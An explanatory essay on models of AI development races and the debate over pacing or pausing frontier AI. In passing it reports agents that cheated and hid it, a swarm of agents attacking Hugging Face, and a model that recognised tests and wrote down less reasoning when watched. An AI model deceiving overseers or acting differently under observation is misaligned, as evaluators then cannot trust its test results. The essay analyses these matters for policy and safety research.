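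With μ = e = 1 and w = 0.5, safety doubles, to 1 for two developers and 0.4 for five. Complete safety requires w to be at least 1 − μ/(ne), which is 50% for two developers, 80% for five and 90% for ten. In this model, the market claim is that w is this large or soon will be. Doubters think w will stay too small or grow too late, and many want developers to agree on s instead of each choosing it under competition. The alignment tax is zero at w = 1 and would be negative if w were greater than 1.

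The same demand for safety therefore achieves less when there are more developers, or when buyers can't see all the safety work they are paying for. Suppose buyers can see only half of the safety work and repay half the cost of what they see. Then w is 0.25, and safety is 0.67 with two developers and 0.27 with five. Safety would be even lower if developers could cut the half that buyers can't see and keep the rest. No one has measured w, and it may differ greatly between work that prevents a customer from losing files and work that prevents a catastrophe that harms everyone.

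The computer scientist The Anh Han and co-authors have published models of the race that include buyers in a different way. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), developers choose in every round whether to follow safety precautions. Those who skip them are faster, and developers share the market in proportion to their speed. But with some probability, the public finds out that a developer has ignored safety, and that developer then earns nothing because nobody adopts its product.

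The threat of exposure deters careless development only if the probability of exposure is high. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a two-player race of the same type, with numerical payoffs. A careful developer that faces a careful rival earns 1.0 per round, and one that switches to careless development earns 2.4 because it takes more of the market and saves the cost of safety. If exposure cut the careless developer's earnings to zero, the chance of exposure would have to exceed 58% per round for carelessness to earn less than care on average. The calculation leaves out the prize for finishing first, which would raise this threshold, and any accident the developer itself might suffer, which would lower it.

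How much the prize matters depends on the length of the race. *To regulate or not* (2019) distinguishes races that end soon from those that last many rounds, and includes developers who are careful only as long as everyone else is. If two equally careful developers compete for a prize worth 100, each can expect 50. In a race of five rounds, that is 10 per round, ten times what careful developers earn from sales in the game above. In a race of a hundred rounds, it is only 0.5 per round. Customers therefore have much more influence over developers who expect to sell AI for decades than over those who expect the race to end in three years. If Amodei is right about how fast AI is advancing, this weakens the market claim, even if buyers care a great deal about safety.

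### Users who check

Buyers in these models learn about carelessness by chance. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), which Han also co-wrote, instead lets users decide how often to check what the developer is doing. It measures a user's trust by how rarely they check, since checking takes effort. Some users always adopt the AI, and some never do. Others check and stop using it if they find it unsafe, and some of these check less often once the developer has behaved well for long enough.

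An example shows why this can go wrong. Suppose a developer earns $10 from each user per round, safety costs it $2 per user per round, and the relationship could last ten rounds. From a user who never checks, a safe developer makes $8 a round and an unsafe one makes $10. A user who always checks leaves an unsafe developer after the first round, so the developer makes only $10 from that user, an average of $1 over the ten rounds. Safety is therefore more profitable if more than about 22% of users check. But once all developers are safe, each user can save money by leaving the checking to others. If enough users stop checking, the share falls below 22% and unsafe development becomes more profitable again.

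A fine of $3 a round for unsafe conduct changes this, because the developer then makes only $7 even from users who never check. Bashir and colleagues find that safe and widely used AI emerges when the penalty for unsafe conduct exceeds the extra cost of safety and users can still afford to check occasionally. Otherwise, their simulations settle into either wide use of unsafe AI or a state where developers are unsafe and nobody adopts the technology. The second state is hard to leave because a developer that makes its product safe bears the extra cost and still has no users.

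The fine requires a regulator that enforces it. In an earlier model, *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), regulators also respond to incentives, and enforcement costs them money. Some users trust an AI system only if they think the regulators are effective. This leads to effective regulation and then to trustworthy AI, provided that regulating doesn't cost too much. The result depends on users' ability to tell good regulators from bad ones, which may be easier than judging an AI system but still isn't easy. Neither model has a prize for finishing first, so both describe the market for established products better than a race to a new technology.

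### What computing power costs

Making computing power more expensive is one way to slow every developer at once. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) ask when this would make AI safer. In their model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance relative to rivals makes a developer more likely to win. The crucial quantity is θ, a form of the alignment tax, which measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves.

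Suppose safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power spent on them. If θ is 0.5 and a developer doubles both budgets, its odds of avoiding disaster rise by 19%. If θ is 1.5, the odds fall by 16%, because the stronger system is harder to secure and the additional safety work doesn't fully make up for that. Higher prices for computing power make developers buy less for both purposes, which in this example improves safety when θ is above 1 and reduces it when θ is below 1.

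Jensen and colleagues note that θ may be low or even negative when the market values only safe systems, as it may with self-driving cars. A general tax on computing power could help where alignment is not a competitive advantage, but where it is, the tax could make AI less safe, because developers would cut research they were otherwise willing to do.

Another result from Jensen and colleagues bears on Anthropic's argument that a careful company should stay at the frontier. Cheaper computing power for a developer that takes safety much more seriously than its rival usually improves safety if only the winner can cause a disaster. If the developer is only somewhat more careful, it often reduces safety, partly because the rival cuts corners to keep up. If developers value performance only as a means of winning, a very large subsidy to any one of them makes disaster unlikely, because that developer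 no longer has to worry about competition. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by solving the model numerically at many chosen values, but did not prove them. The model also assumes that developers choose once and can't leave the race.

### When both sides would rather pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply similar mathematics to two states that are each trying to build superintelligence. The paper is a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely. Each state either races, with a 15% chance that its AI escapes control if it wins, or pauses, which removes the risk but makes it slower. Four quantities determine what they do:

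- the capability gap Δ between the leading state and the other;
- the winner's advantage W, which is 0 if the loser shares all the benefits and 1 if the winner takes everything;
- the cost C of losing control of the AI, where 1 is the value of a safe victory;
- technological uncertainty σ, which makes it harder to predict who will win.

Armstrong and colleagues treated a disaster as no worse than losing to a hated rival. In the preprint, the harm from a disaster, C, can be much larger than anything a state could gain by winning, which makes new outcomes possible. The table applies the preprint's formulas to two equally capable states, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. The last column shows how confident a state must be that the other will pause before it prefers to pause too.

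| C | Both pause | Pause alone | Race alone | Both race | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.28 | No amount is enough |
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.06 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 79% |
| 5 | 0.50 | −0.43 | 0.08 | −0.33 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.50 | −1.04 | −0.53 | −1.08 | None |

At C = 1, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which Roussel and colleagues call the Preemption regime. At C = 2 and C = 5, each state prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races, which they call Trust. At C = 10, each does better by pausing even if the other races, which they call Safe Harmony. For equal states, Preemption gives way to Trust when C is about 1.6, and Trust gives way to Safe Harmony at about 8.9. Lowering W to 0.7 reduces these thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9. Greater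 uncertainty about who will win also lowers them.

In the remaining regime, Subversion, the state that is ahead pauses while the laggard races. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states chose the same policy. The leader would pause on its own if C were above about 1.35, because its lead makes racing unnecessary. The laggard would keep racing until C reached about 3.6, because carelessness gives it its best chance of catching up. Subversion therefore occurs between these two values of C.

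Aditya Sinha, in a column for The New Indian Express, calls *We Must Pace the Frontier* "a Subversion document". Amodei wants to slow development while using export controls to keep China behind, and Sinha objects that a laggard stops when it fears catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. The formulas support his point about the laggard's motives, since a wider gap makes it keep racing at a higher C. But a wider gap also makes its racing less dangerous. If the leader pauses in the example above, the laggard wins about 38% of the time, so the risk of catastrophe is 5.7%. If the leader's chance of winning under equal policies were 98%, the laggard would win about 8% of the time and the risk would be 1.1%. Both figures are well below the 15% risk of a mutual race.

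The preprint's result relies heavily on the assumption that a pause makes AI completely safe. If a pause only reduced the risk from 15% to 10%, a state would have to fear catastrophe much more before it would give up the chance of winning. The model also assumes that both states have the same estimate of C. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates have been rising, citing expert statements, polls and new safety institutes, but none of this evidence measures C, and they accept that competition still dominates. They acknowledge that the model omits repeated moves, additional states and domestic politics, among other things.

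*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, gives five conditions that help companies cooperate on safety and would make the Trust regime easier to escape. The first is high trust between developers, which corresponds to the last column of the table. The other four concern payoffs: companies cooperate more readily when they gain much from mutual caution, lose little if a rival doesn't reciprocate, gain little by exploiting a cautious rival, and all suffer badly if nobody is careful. In the table, raising C from 2 to 5 lowers the payoffs from pausing alone and racing alone by the same amount. The payoff from mutual racing falls further, from 0.13 to −0.33, while mutual pausing is still worth 0.50, so much less trust is enough for a company to pause.

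Askell and colleagues think that AI companies have the usual commercial incentives to make safe products, but that these incentives are weaker than in other industries, largely because consumers know so little about the risks. They are less certain than most authors that there is a race at all. Companies that enter a market later can learn from the first company's mistakes and copy its research, and if being first isn't worth much, companies have little reason to cut corners to get there. They also assume that companies are driven purely by profit, though they don't believe this, and warn that the assumption can become self-fulfilling.

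### Races that continue for years

These states and companies would behave differently if they could watch one another and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can do so, each choosing its speed of development at every moment. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research, rises at a constant speed that is slower than the companies' maximum speed of development. Whenever the more capable company is above the threshold, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits. The companies care only about profit. Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means staying level with the threshold.

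Suppose that racing instead of pacing would make a company's profits grow by an extra 20% a year if its rival's progress stayed the same, but only by an extra 10% if the rival raced too. Suppose also that the risk of disaster is constant above the threshold. If that risk is below 10% a year, two companies that start level can't sustain pacing, because racing is worth more to both. Between 10% and 20%, either racing or pacing can be an equilibrium, and both companies prefer pacing. Above 20%, mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a company in the lead gains by slowing down at least briefly, even if its rival never will.

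In the middle range, a threat can sustain pacing. Each company keeps to the safe pace as long as the other does, and races forever if the other departs from it. This works only if each company detects the other's departure soon enough. A company that conceals its internal models can build a lead before its rival notices. In the example, if safety can advance at half the companies' maximum speed and they discount future profits by 25% a year, a risk of 15% a year would sustain pacing even with a four-year delay between development and disclosure. At 11%, the delay could be no longer than about eight months. Fudenberg and Koh think embedded evaluators could make pacing easier to sustain, because they would reveal internal progress before deployment.

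This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information made the race more dangerous. But in their model each team decides only once, so a team that learns its rival is close can only respond by taking more risks. In a continuing race it can also punish a rival that speeds up, and knowing this gives the rival a reason not to. So evaluators would probably help by reporting when a developer breaks an agreed pace, while reporting who is ahead when there is no agreement might make the race more dangerous. Evaluators may also miss some important work. Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, observes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that research on algorithms is much harder to monitor than access to computing power.

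The model assumes that safety progresses at a fixed speed, which favours slowing down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the same point in words. If developers race, they spend less time at each level of capability, so they can expect to have done less safety research by the time they reach the next one. The assumption of a fixed speed may be too simple if AI systems do much of the alignment research, because stronger systems might then speed up safety progress. Carlsmith expects such automation to help a great deal but thinks the AI systems would also need time.

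Fudenberg and Koh also leave out small accidents, since the only disaster in their model ends the game. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a pessimistic account of their effect. If a developer expects its rival to deploy an equally dangerous system, waiting doesn't remove the danger, and the developer may as well deploy first. The size of the catastrophe then doesn't affect its decision, and neither does an accident that serves as a warning, because the prize is as large as before. By contrast, in the model of Roussel and colleagues, an accident that raised both states' estimate of C from 1 to 5 would turn a hopeless race into one that diplomacy could stop. The two models disagree because only Roussel and colleagues' allows a mutual pause. OpenAI's pauses after its incidents in 2026 suggest that accidents can change a developer's conduct for a while, but they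 don't show whether the change would last if a rival pressed on.

### Slowing down alone

A developer that slows down without an agreement makes the world safer only if its own progress was creating the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk depends on whichever company is ahead. If two companies are level and one slows, the other becomes the leader and the risk continues to grow. If the leader slows, the world is safer until its rival catches up. Whether slowing was worthwhile for the leader depends on what happens after that. In one of their numerical examples, a leader facing a rival committed to racing ends up with about 1.5% less by slowing first than by racing immediately. The risk in that example is high enough that both companies prefer mutual pacing, so the leader would have slowed if it had expected the rival to join it at the safe pace.

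A large lead helps in most of the models. Under the preprint's assumptions, one of two equal states will pause alone only if C exceeds 8.9, while the leader in the Subversion example will do so if C exceeds 1.35. In the public version of Armstrong and colleagues' race, a lead directly increases safety. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader too far ahead of the safety threshold may prefer to keep racing, because safety would take too long to catch up and the existing systems would remain dangerous in the meantime.

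The developer in second place might also gain by stopping. *Pause from behind* argues that if this developer credibly gives up, the leader can spend its lead on safety instead of speed, though the essay acknowledges that its argument may be missing a condition. Armstrong and colleagues' formula for full information gives a similar result. With enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the second developer's expected payoff from losing is 0.3. If the second developer withdraws and the next team is at least 0.5 behind, the leader chooses complete safety and the payoff rises to 0.5. With enmity of 1, the second developer gains nothing by withdrawing, because it considers the leader's success as bad as a disaster. The idea therefore depends on the second developer preferring the leader's success to a disaster, and on other rivals being far behind.

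### People who play the race

Real decision-makers may not calculate in any of these ways. In the role-play game Intelligence Rising, participants play the leaders of governments and AI companies as the technology advances. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports patterns across these games. Races developed even when only companies were competing, particularly when governments gave them a lot of freedom. When two American companies focused on beating each other, they tended to neglect safety. In many games, a dice roll determined whether humanity survived. Humanity's chances were best when players recognised the size of the problem early, built trust over years and then reached agreements with strict verification.

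These games include much that the formal models omit, such as misunderstandings, personal relationships and gradual changes of mind, but they are weaker evidence about cause and effect. The designers decided how dangerous the technology would be and what outcomes the dice could produce, so the frequency of disasters reflects their beliefs as well as the players' choices. Players do not risk losing a real company or election by being cautious. They also know that the game is about the risks of AI, which should make them more careful than real executives, yet many of them raced anyway.

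*Humans Are More Diverse* replaces the role-play with a simple game that researchers can repeat many times, and compares how people and frontier language models play it. The models adopted more extreme policies than people did, and people varied more, which is a reason not to use AI players as stand-ins for human executives in such studies. The game also makes carelessness more profitable in every round, and the only downside is a growing risk to the careless company itself. A player who chooses safety may therefore be protecting its own winnings rather than accepting a loss to prevent harm to everyone else.

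## The case for slowing capability work, and the objections to it

Models of a race between developers mostly assume that going slower makes AI safer. People who want developers to slow down have to give reasons for believing this. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI systems are becoming more capable faster than people are learning to align and check them.
2. The resulting gap is dangerous.
3. More time would narrow it.
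4. Competition will not give developers that time.

The evidence that capability is accelerating is fairly good. Amodei dates a drastic acceleration to roughly the summer of 2026, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports a finding by METR that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. But automated audits suggested that misalignment fell during 2025. The case for slowing capability work depends on whether capability is improving faster than alignment, and nobody measures the two on the same scale.

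Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one chief executive's forecast. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, which disclaims any special knowledge of AI, doubts that the Hugging Face agents acted of their own volition. It also argues that new risks usually look like old ones and need less sweeping remedies than alarmed people propose. Volition matters little here, since an agent that cheats only because its training rewarded cheating can do just as much damage. The argument about remedies is stronger, because ordinary security and monitoring might have stopped that attack, and developers can improve both without slowing down. It is less clear that these measures would stop a much more capable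 swarm.

Carlsmith gives the most general account of why time matters. He distinguishes safety progress (the ability to develop new levels of capability safely), risk evaluation (the ability to track and forecast the danger), and capability restraint (the ability to hold development back when safety requires it). If developers need two years to make the next generation of models safe and will build it in one, even excellent researchers will fail unless someone can make the developers wait. Carlsmith says that people who accept that this could realistically happen, but still oppose restraint, in effect plan to die in it. That is unfair to someone who thinks restraint would fail or make matters worse, and he takes both possibilities seriously. His firmest recommendation is "building the brakes", so that governments and companies can slow down if the evidence gets worse. This appeals to people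 who aren't yet convinced of the danger. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, are uncertain how serious the risks will be, but they also want the United States to prepare now with policies it would be unlikely to regret.

The claim that the market won't supply the time concerns both rivals and customers. Rivalry makes each company reluctant to slow down first. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on precautions for the new DNA technologies, with Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Two cases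 can't establish that commercial rivals never hold back. But customers also have little reason to pay for this kind of caution, even if they value alignment, because they are buying today's model and the extra time would go into the next one.

### From a slower pace to a long halt

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei thinks this made little sense because researchers could not have used the time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment risks was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do both, and he calls them an "almost endless gold mine" of insight. His objection is reasonable for a pause meant for laboratory research but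 weaker for a pause with other purposes, since governments could have spent the six months setting up independent evaluators, which does not require a model that can deceive.

Amodei now wants an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. His plan starts with evaluators inside each company, then moves to coordination among developers in democratic countries, and finally to an attempt at global agreement. In November he added several proposals for legislation, including a waiting period before developers may use a new frontier model to improve its successors. Dean Ball, who signed an open letter in favour of pacing, says in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* that he and most signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown that would still leave progress much faster than it is today.

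OpenAI would tie progress to demonstrated safeguards. Its leaders, unlike Amodei, also propose limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, because even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. On this view, developers would sometimes have to wait even after alignment had caught up. OpenAI says the limits could rise as safety techniques and human capabilities improve. Altman calls the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI leaves open who would enforce the limits.

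The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, wants a pause in AI development before negotiations begin. Lifland's (2026) *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to reach an international agreement. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. The group's preferred agreement, Plan A, includes a pause of a couple of years, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*.

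Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go furthest. According to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), they want nations to ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it, and research into better algorithms, under a treaty with no end date. But they do seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay.

These people differ mainly over how long alignment will take. Amodei believes a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks making it very small requires many years. None of the proposals for pacing or a pause would take existing products away from customers. 80,000 Hours points out that if developers stopped building anything more powerful tomorrow, people could keep using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as they do now.

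### What a pause does to the gap

Suppose we measure an agent's capability by the length of task it can complete, and its dependable alignment by the length of task over which its developer can rely on it to behave. Both start at 8 hours. Capability doubles every 4 months and dependable alignment every 8. The eight-month figure is invented, because nobody has measured alignment on a scale like this. After a year, the agent can complete 64-hour tasks, but its developer can rely on it for only about 23 hours, a gap of 2.8 times.

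If the developer now stopped all capability work, alignment would need one and a half doublings to catch up, which would take 12 months. A six-week pause would reduce the gap only from 2.8 to about 2.5, and six weeks after the developer resumed work, the gap would be back to 2.8. The table compares other choices the developer could make at the end of the first year.

| From the end of year 1 | Gap after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
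|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 2.8 | 8.0 | 22.6 |
| Six-week pause, then full speed | 2.8 | 6.2 | 17.4 |
| 12-month pause, then full speed | 2.8 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Capability doubles every 8 months | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Capability doubles every 16 months | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

With the short pause, the developer reaches every later level of capability with about 14% more dependable alignment than it would otherwise have had, and the gap reaches any given size about three months later. But a one-off pause can only delay the gap's growth. To close the gap and keep it closed, developers must hold capability growth to a slower rate or speed up alignment research.

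Actual measures may also slow capability much less than the pause in the example, which stopped all capability work. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks applies only to pretraining, the long first stage of training, while other research continues. Lifland estimates that this will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the model he used understates the effect slightly. A waiting period slows the rate of progress because it applies again to each new model. He estimates that a period of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every incremental improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates are highly uncertain.

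Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that such measures are too small. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. Häggström supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate today's systems from dangerous ones. The waiting periods would then add up to 12 weeks. He compares the industry to a driver in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, who should stop instead of slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres per hour.

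The example also assumes that alignment research improves safety at a known rate. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a regulator who does not know the rate. Gan's model begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI surpasses top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control. The regulator promises to keep the risk to around 1% a month and, so that a rival cannot take the lead, to delay no stage of progress by more than a year.

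Without further safety research, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the first promise allows. Meeting that limit requires halving the danger about 5.8 times. In Gan's central scenario, each halving takes 2.9 months even when the laboratory devotes all its computing power to safety, so this would take about 17 months. The second promise allows 30 months in total, the original 18 plus 12. The regulator can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. In practice it must be somewhat more productive than that, because the laboratory also needs computing power to develop the models. If research falls short, the regulator must accept more danger or more delay.

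Gan finds that a laboratory can come close to the best possible result by working only on safety at first and then developing capability at its original speed. When productivity is just high enough to keep both promises this way, one such policy leaves an 8% chance of losing control of AI for good, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. That risk is still very high. The model's starting figures are also the AI Futures Project's judgements, so it is more useful for showing what the answer depends on than for predicting it.

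Slowing down can even increase the danger in this model. A powerful system already in use carries some risk every month, and a slower schedule means more months of exposure at each stage. The risk of creating a stronger system depends on how far capability advances, however long that takes. If the extra time produced no progress in safety research, a slower schedule would therefore add the first kind of risk without reducing the second.

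### How anyone would know that alignment had caught up

In the example, the developer knows the size of the gap. Real developers would have to argue for it, for example with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. A regulator could require one before each step forward. Lifland thinks governments should have the power to block dangerous training and releases, but he expects contested judgement calls because the science of assessing AI risk is so immature. He puts more hope in caps on the computing power that companies use for AI research. An inspector can check a cap more easily than a safety case, but Gan's analysis suggests that a cap would fix the pace of development and let the danger depend on how productive safety research turns out to be. A limit on risk would hold the danger steady and let the pace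 depend on that research, but someone would have to measure the risk.

OpenAI suggests using perplexity to decide when a model has crossed a capability threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that laboratories would find it hard to compare their perplexity values and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom, citing TechCrunch. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values. Even a perfect version of the measure would show only that a model had reached some level of capability, not whether it was aligned.

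For alignment, OpenAI proposes basing the first threshold on monitorability, or how reliably people can tell what a model is doing. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes a November essay in which Pachocki had already called on developers to agree on the monitoring improvements they need before each threshold. But OpenAI says that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. For example, 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. OpenAI released the model after the testers said they could not determine whether it was safe.

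A model's ability to recognise tests weakens the evidence that any safety case could offer. Suppose evaluators run 1,000 tests and see no misconduct. If the model took every test for real work, they could be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3% of such situations. If it recognised half the tests, the other 500 would support a limit of only about 0.6%, and only if the evaluators knew which tests those were. If a model recognises dramatic tests more easily than dull ones, evaluators would learn least about the situations that worry them most. A safety gap could also seem to close only because models got better at passing tests.

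Carlsmith calls halting further progress "red-lighting" and approving a further step "green-lighting", which he considers much harder to organise internationally. Countries could agree on a halt first and settle the terms of approval later, but they would need those terms soon if the halt could not last long. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who wants people to keep control of AI through better alignment and monitoring, faces a similar problem. Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* reports that this approach would require a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak knows of no good way to set or enforce one.

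Even if developers disagree about what would show that alignment has caught up, they could agree on signs that it has not, such as a model breaking out of its test environment. A rule that stopped development until the company had explained and corrected such failures would be easier to apply than one that required proof of safety, but it would miss failures that nobody noticed.

### The size of the lead over China

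Politicians most readily object that a slowdown would let China win. Donald Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, likewise said that a ban on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Roussel and colleagues report that the institute cited Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan to work towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

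The strength of this objection depends on the size of the American lead. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project puts the lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, presumably because Chinese developers advance more slowly. A country that slows down alone can gain only about as much time as its lead. Suppose Chinese developers were six months behind and advanced at the same speed as American ones. If American developers stopped, their lead would last six months. If they went at half speed, it would last a year, but they would still gain only six months, because they could have done that year's work in six months at full speed.

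In the earlier example, four to eight months would multiply dependable alignment by between 1.4 and 2, too little to close a gap of 2.8, which would take a full year. The lead might therefore be just long enough for the shorter end of the year or two that Amodei wants. It would be far too short for the many years that Lifland thinks necessary, so Lifland thinks an international agreement is likely to be essential. Amodei answers that the United States can restrain China in other ways, such as by controlling chip exports, that it must weigh the fear of losing against the need for safety, and that its advantage is large enough for reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz accepts all of these answers.

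However, chip controls and an agreement may interfere with each other. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and keep American dominance. Lifland tries to avoid this problem by having a country pause first, so that it would be asking China to join it in a sacrifice. The risk is that China would use the extra time to keep developing AI. Game models suggest that China would stop only if its leaders feared a catastrophe enough, and a pause might be some evidence to them that the fear was genuine. The AI Futures Project's Plan A puts international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but its *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that in reality it may be good to start with domestic rules.

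A careful company that considers stopping alone faces a version of the same objection. The writer Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes telling concerned companies and employees to stop regardless of what others do. He thinks a global pause probably won't happen, and that without one, people's chances depend on having careful developers in the race. Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everybody needs a very good reason to continue. He also thinks that researchers who resign and explain why have plainly succeeded in raising the alarm. They disagree partly about how much a careful developer achieves by staying. If the careful company is only slightly safer than the one that would replace it, little safety is lost when it leaves, and its warning may do more good than staying would.

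### Research that needs stronger models

Amodei's reason for rejecting a pause in 2023 can also count against slowing down now. If researchers could learn little about alignment from the weak models of that time, they may learn far more from the models of 2028 than from today's, and a slowdown would delay those models. Stronger models could also do much of the research themselves.

Supporters of slowing down reply that researchers still have more to learn from current models. Agents already conspire to cheat and conceal what they have done, so researchers can study real examples of failures they once had to imagine. Automated alignment research would also still take time, as Carlsmith points out.

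This leaves open when best to pause. In Gan's model, safety research can become more productive as capability rises, which favours waiting, but a late pause cannot undo the danger people face before it begins. Suppose a month of research would reduce the remaining danger by 10% now, or by 20% next year. Waiting is better only if the chance of a catastrophe during the year is small enough. The Hugging Face incident is a reason to pause earlier, since an internal research model had already caused harm outside the company.

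### Progress saved up during a pause

A pause might only delay progress, which would then come all at once. Factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep having ideas, so developers could advance faster after the pause than before it. Specialists call this built-up capacity an overhang. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that it would make a long pause unstable. Under Plan A, companies would publish new algorithms, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. Anyone who broke the agreement could use all the banned methods at once and might reach superintelligence within a week. The number of companies and countries able to do this would grow throughout the 2030s.

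The effect could be large even if nobody cheats. In Gan's scenario, computing power quadruples in a year, and in one of his examples that increase doubles the speed of research. If a laboratory paused capability work for 12 months and then used its usual share of the much larger stock of computing power, his equations imply that it would finish the 18-month development period only about five months late, because faster work after the pause would make up more than half of the lost time.

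Gan's own policy avoids this by limiting what the laboratory may do when it resumes. A laboratory that normally spends half its computing power on capability research would need only an eighth of that computing power after a year's pause to repeat its original schedule. It could use the rest to serve customers and do more safety research. A pause therefore need not end in a jump if the rules continue afterwards and a regulator can verify how companies use their computing power. Verification gets harder as algorithms improve. Carlsmith notes that any computing power outside the rules then becomes steadily more dangerous, which limits how long countries that distrust each other could maintain a halt. The overhang is therefore a more serious problem for a long halt than for a modest slowdown, under which developers would use most improvements as they arrived.

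### What people lose by waiting

About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing, so people who would otherwise have lived to benefit might die during a delay. He compares humanity to a patient deciding whether to have an operation that might kill them, when their severe heart disease will kill them without it.

In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, since they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence immediately has a probability x of killing everyone, it still increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or x is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. These figures compare launching immediately with never launching, which few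 people who want a slowdown propose.

Bostrom also asks how long it is worth waiting for safety to improve. In a simplified version of his model, an immediate launch has a 20% chance of killing everyone, each year of research reduces that chance by a fifth, and 2.5% of people die each year, which corresponds to an average of 40 years left to live. An immediate launch gives a person alive today an 80% chance of reaching the new era. Waiting one year raises the chance to 0.975 × 0.84, or 82%, and waiting three years raises it to its maximum of a little over 83%. After that, the additional deaths during the wait outweigh the gain in safety.

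The answer is sensitive to the death rate. About 0.8% of the world's population actually dies each year, since most people are not close to the end of their lives. With that figure, the best wait in the example rises from three years to about eight. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years. Very fast safety progress favours an earlier launch because the danger soon falls to an acceptable level, and so does very slow progress, because waiting then achieves little. His conclusion therefore depends as much on the productivity of safety research as Gan's does.

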